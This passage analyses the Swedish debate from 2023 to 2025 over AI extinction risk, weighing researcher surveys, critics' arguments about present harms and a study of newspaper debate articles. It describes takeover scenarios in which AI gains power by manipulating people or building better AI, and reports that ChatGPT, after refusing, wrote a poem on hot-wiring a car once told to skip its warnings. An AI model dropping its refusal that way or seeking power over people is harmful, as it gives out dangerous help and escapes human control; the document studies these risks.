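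The evidence about who had not responded improved. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that worried people would have no special reason to accept. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Women, people working in industry and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the group. People who had studied in Asia responded a little less often and gave higher risk estimates, which would bias the result downwards.

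Grace's best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before, and so had little reason to take part out of fear, gave the same median risk of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall, 5 percent. This is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't support Tegmark's claim, because with a median of 5 percent, fewer than half of the group can have given 10 percent or more.

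Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey made respondents assume that machines would one day be better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions never specified how extinction would come about. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the argument for AI extinction, and that at least one survey ought to ask about it. The 2025 paper's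 acknowledgments list Tegmark among the many people who helped with the research.

The deeper objection is that AI researchers may have no special ability to forecast such things. Sundin compared them to the Wright brothers answering questions about the safety of jumbo jets, and Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. In the same study, people with a strong forecasting record put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent. Grace argues that the surveys can refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. They do refute it, and Tegmark also wanted Time's readers to know that some people in the field are worried.

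### A different question, a different answer

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33 percent that the two are about equal, and 9 percent that the risks are greater. The team also asked an open question about what worried the researchers most about AI. Karanam sorted the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and found that only about 3 percent named a threat to human existence. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were each named more often. Another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

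This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. But it weakens the asteroid comparison. Astronomers who gave an asteroid a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity would presumably mention it first, so many of the AI researchers' percentages may be loosely held guesses.

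Grace, who has a rival survey to defend, puts the London survey's response rate at 4 percent, the figure Sundin had wrongly given for hers. If the choice of some researchers not to answer is a reason to doubt Tegmark's number, it is a stronger reason to doubt the London survey's.

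## How did the Swedish debate weigh extinction against present harms, from 2023 to 2025?

Like the researchers in the London survey, many Swedish critics of Tegmark and Häggström worried more about misuse and misinformation than about extinction. The argument had begun in Göteborgs-Posten by February 2023, a month before the pause letter.

### The argument in Göteborgs-Posten

On 18 February the newspaper published a debate article that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish debate articles, it argued that AI was developing too fast and that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI. The study doesn't name the writer, but it was probably Häggström, who debated OpenAI's role in the newspaper around that time and wrote a final rejoinder (Häggström, *OpenAI and the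 Manhattan project*, 2023).

Six days later Göteborgs-Posten ran the article that Moa Johansson had co-written, under a headline that translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Johansson expanded on her view in GU Journal that spring, saying that fraudsters, spammers and people who run political influence campaigns can use language models to tailor messages to different groups of readers, and that the models also consume a great deal of energy. She saw no scientific evidence that the models want to replace humans, and no imminent risk of extinction.

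Häggström responds to the claim that AI is "nowhere near general intelligence" by arguing that an AI could threaten human control without beating humans at everything. It would only have to beat them at enough of the skills that matter for taking power. In the Fri Tanke afterword, he recalls an AI-controlled television camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed the linesman's bald head instead. People laugh at such failures and conclude that AI is harmless, but he is concerned with two particular skills, manipulating people through language and developing better AI. On this view, the tailored propaganda that worries Johansson is an early form of such manipulation.

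Häggström also answered the claim that a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot want anything. *Are large language models intelligent?* (Häggström, 2023) distinguishes what a system is trained to do from what it ends up doing. Evolution "trained" humans to have offspring, yet nobody would say that a traffic safety adviser who recommends seat belts is merely trying to procreate. This shows that a model could acquire goals its makers did not intend, but not that ChatGPT had done so, and Johansson was asking for evidence about existing systems.

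By 2025 there was better evidence about the speed of AI progress. In the May 2025 lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had risen from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average. With such rapid growth, ChatGPT's distance from general intelligence in early 2023 was a poor guide to how much time remained.

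Johansson also argued that present harms deserve more attention. Häggström never denied that they matter. In March 2023 he wrote in the technology newspaper Ny Teknik that discrimination, disinformation and spam were important to deal with, but that the greatest risk lay in AGI. In the afterword he connects present harms to that risk with an example. ChatGPT refused to write a poem about how to hot-wire a car, then wrote it when the user told it to skip the warnings. Häggström thought society could more or less live with such lapses, but he was alarmed that OpenAI had worked hard to train them away and failed. He saw this as a bad sign for anyone hoping to control a much stronger system.

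This is a good reason for people who fear extinction to study present failures, but a less persuasive way to rank the two. "Society can live with it" is a judgement about total harm, and it offers little to someone who has lost her savings to a fraudster or been refused a loan by a biased program.

### Who profits from the fear?

Adam Wickberg of KTH attacked the warnings on different grounds. In *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (Wickberg, 2023), he mainly argues that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. He opens with the hype around AI and OpenAI's stated goal of building AGI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, says will dramatically increase humanity's prosperity. KTH announced the article on 19 June as a contribution to a "cultural debate" but did not name the newspaper that printed it.

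A warning can be true even if a company gains from it, so Wickberg's claim does not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. The pause letter would also be strange advertising for OpenAI, because its signatories wanted to stop the company from training its next big model.

Like Wickberg, Häggström doubted what the AI companies said and suspected that talk of future danger could serve a company well. In February 2023 OpenAI published a document about its plans for AGI that expressed great concern for safety. Häggström borrowed a comparison from the American blogger Scott Alexander, in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps pumping oil in the meantime. He concluded that somebody should stop OpenAI.

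Tegmark later supplied some evidence for Wickberg's suspicion. In an October 2025 interview with the American radio programme The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he said the heads of the AI companies usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". An executive who says this is using the danger as a reason to keep building. But Wickberg was wrong to use the word "only", because fear can also lead to laws that cost the companies money, and Tegmark was trying to bring about such a law.

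### The wrong focus

Other academics thought the debate was overlooking less dramatic losses. Thomas Hellström, a professor of computer science in Umeå, feared that AI would reduce people's need and ability to write, and the value of what they wrote. He raised this worry on Dagens Nyheter's culture pages in June 2023 and summarised it in *The rise of AI will diminish our confidence in the written word* (Hellström, 2023).

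In a September article, Uppsala University's *Ulf Danielsson* (2023), the theoretical physicist Ulf Danielsson complains that the AI debate humanises technology. He says people treat AI as superior to the human brain, and therefore as their salvation or downfall, although human and artificial intelligence differ greatly. He suggests that the great danger may be that people stop thinking for themselves out of convenience.

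The complaint about humanising does not address the argument of *Life 3.0*, which does not depend on machines having human feelings. It applies better to Tegmark's later language. In the 2025 radio interview, he asked listeners to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species", which suggests something with a will and a tribe of its own.

Danielsson and Häggström have similar concerns about convenience. In his 2025 lecture, Häggström described "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society without any machine rebelling. His first example was a recent study in Nature, in which doctors who could consult an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. The study covered only diagnosis through text, and Häggström thought it far too early to say that AI had overtaken doctors. But if human involvement makes results worse, employers will want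 to remove it, and companies that keep people in charge on principle will lose to those that do not. If this happened in one sector after another, humans would eventually no longer govern society. People handing over their thinking today would be the first step in that process.

On 30 November Svenska Dagbladet published an interview headed "Researcher: Max Tegmark brilliant but has the wrong focus" (translated from Swedish). The record of the interview, *Forskare* (2023), is on the website of the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo, so the researcher may have worked there. The record doesn't include the researcher's name or argument, or anything by Tegmark that the researcher was answering.

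Häggström had already replied to the best-known version of the complaint about focus, a Nature editorial from the summer of 2023 that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In the Fri Tanke afterword, he calls it a bad habit to set the two kinds of risk against each other, especially when, as in the editorial, nobody argues that the larger risk is absent. He argues that people should stop talking about extinction if there is no risk of it but would be mad to ignore the risk if it exists, so someone has to examine whether it is real.

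Häggström is right that nobody can call the focus on extinction wrong without some estimate of the danger, but that estimate alone doesn't settle the priorities. Someone could think the risk of extinction is sizeable and still work on fraud, because governments know how to reduce fraud and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

### Did extinction crowd out everything else?

Bruinsma and colleagues collected data that can test the critics' claim that talk of extinction hid the real problems. They searched a Swedish press archive for debate and opinion articles on AI published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. The search produced 318 articles, and 74 of them did more than mention AI in passing.

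Three academics (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided the articles among themselves and sorted each one by its core argument. "Short-term risk" meant a concrete, current problem, such as racial bias in police facial recognition. "Long-term risk" meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. An article that mentioned a risk only in passing counted as "no risk".

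| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Companies | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Companies and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Long-term risk was the main subject of 15 percent of the articles, and short-term risk of 42 percent. The study's text gives slightly different totals for every group except academics, so the smaller numbers are approximate. After the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risks increased the most, while those on long-term risks increased less. If fear of extinction had been reducing discussion of present harms on the debate pages, articles on long-term risks should have increased more than those on short-term risks.

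A few people wrote most of the warnings about long-term or existential dangers. Among the academic authors, computer scientists appear 15 times, 13 of them on articles about short-term risks and none on articles about long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four of the eleven long-term articles. Bruinsma and colleagues don't name this person, but they describe Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, as a leading voice in the debate, and it is hard to think of another candidate. A physicist appears only once, also on a long-term article. If the researchers counted Tegmark as a physicist, he wrote at most one of the 74 articles, and his fame in Sweden must have come from interviews, radio and other parts of the newspapers.

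The study has weaknesses. Each article apparently had only one coder, so nobody can check how often two readers would have agreed. Johansson, a party to the dispute, co-wrote the study and two of the articles in its sample, although her colleagues coded those two. The label "long-term" also somewhat favors her side, because Häggström does not expect AGI to be far away. The researchers counted debate articles, not news, and Aftonbladet's front page on the day of the pause letter could have given readers a very different impression.

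The Swedish pattern is not unusual. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract the harms described in English-language news from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Harms to society ranked first, followed by threats to legal rights.

### Ridicule, or an argument about China?

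Bruinsma and colleagues did not measure tone, so their figures can't directly test Olsson's claim that the pause letter met mostly ridicule. A better test is FUF's *Week 15* (2023), a round-up of Swedish opinion pages by a global development association. It covers a week in April when AI was one of the two main subjects. Aftonbladet ran an editorial headlined "Elon Musk is right, it's time for an AI break", and Svenska Dagbladet's editorial writers asked whether AI development had to pause. Aftonbladet also printed two articles by Sundin against the pause and one by Häggström in favour. One week is a small sample, but that week the newspapers treated the proposal as a serious question.

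Sundin's main objection was that democratic countries led AI development, and a pause would let China, Russia and others catch up or even take the lead. Häggström replied that such talk fuels the race, and that Sundin took for granted that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to cooperate. In the Fri Tanke afterword, he added that Chinese companies seemed to lack the resources to take the lead in the next few years. That makes Sundin's objection weak against a six-month pause, though it would be much stronger against a halt with no end date.

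In his closing reply, Sundin called the risks "pure speculation" and a fantasy with no facts behind it, which comes close to ridicule. According to Häggström, Sundin then wrote on Twitter that the risk of AGI destroying humanity was zero percent because people would prevent it. Häggström also hoped they would, but to do so they would have to take the risk seriously beforehand, which Sundin was advising them not to do.

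### From a pause to a ban

The Swedish government gave Sundin a seat on its AI commission in December 2023, as Häggström pointed out when he defended Tegmark the following March. This gave a firm opponent of the pause an official role in shaping advice on AI. Evidence about the debate after that comes from blogs, Häggström's lecture and Tegmark's American interview, not the four newspapers, so it can show how the arguments changed but not how much space the newspapers gave them.

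Häggström had become more pessimistic about politics. In his 2025 lecture he called for an emergency brake on the most powerful systems. He described the international AI summit in Paris that February as a low point, where politicians competed to promise investment and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Häggström drew some hope from opinion polls that seemed to show the public opposed building superhuman AI, and he asked his audience to help mobilise the public.

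That October, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be developed safely. Tegmark argued for the ban on the American programme The World and added that "everybody needs to have a say" in the decision.

Instead of a temporary halt in training stronger models, which the pause letter had sought, the new signatories wanted an indefinite ban on superintelligence, which did not yet exist, and they left present-day AI alone. This makes the proposal easier to support for someone who likes chatbots and fears what may follow, but harder to enforce. An inspector can measure how much computing power a company uses, as the institute suggested in 2023, but a company may not know that it has built a superintelligence until it has done so. The lack of an end date also makes Sundin's question about China pressing, because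 a ban that only some countries obeyed would give the others as much time as they needed.

The new demand differed little from Häggström's earlier position. He had told GU Journal in the spring of 2023 that he supported an indefinite international ban, with rules as strict as those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Tegmark cites human cloning to argue that a ban is possible. He told The World that cloning people could have made somebody a fortune, but scientists and the public found it repellent, and it became taboo and then illegal. The example shows that societies can refuse a profitable technology. But nobody had built an industry on the intermediate steps toward human cloning, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence, gaining money and allies for the next step.

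He also said less about extinction than he had in the opening of his *Sommar* talk. He still argued from power, saying that humans keep tigers in cages because humans are smarter, and that a smarter species could do the same to humans. But he said that if humanity survived, he also wanted his two-year-old son to have a meaningful future, and that he did not want people to become economically obsolete. He contrasted this obsolescence with AI tools that people control, for curing cancer or preventing traffic accidents. A Swedish reader who had sided with Johansson in 2023 could share Tegmark's concerns about meaning and work without believing that AI would kill anyone.
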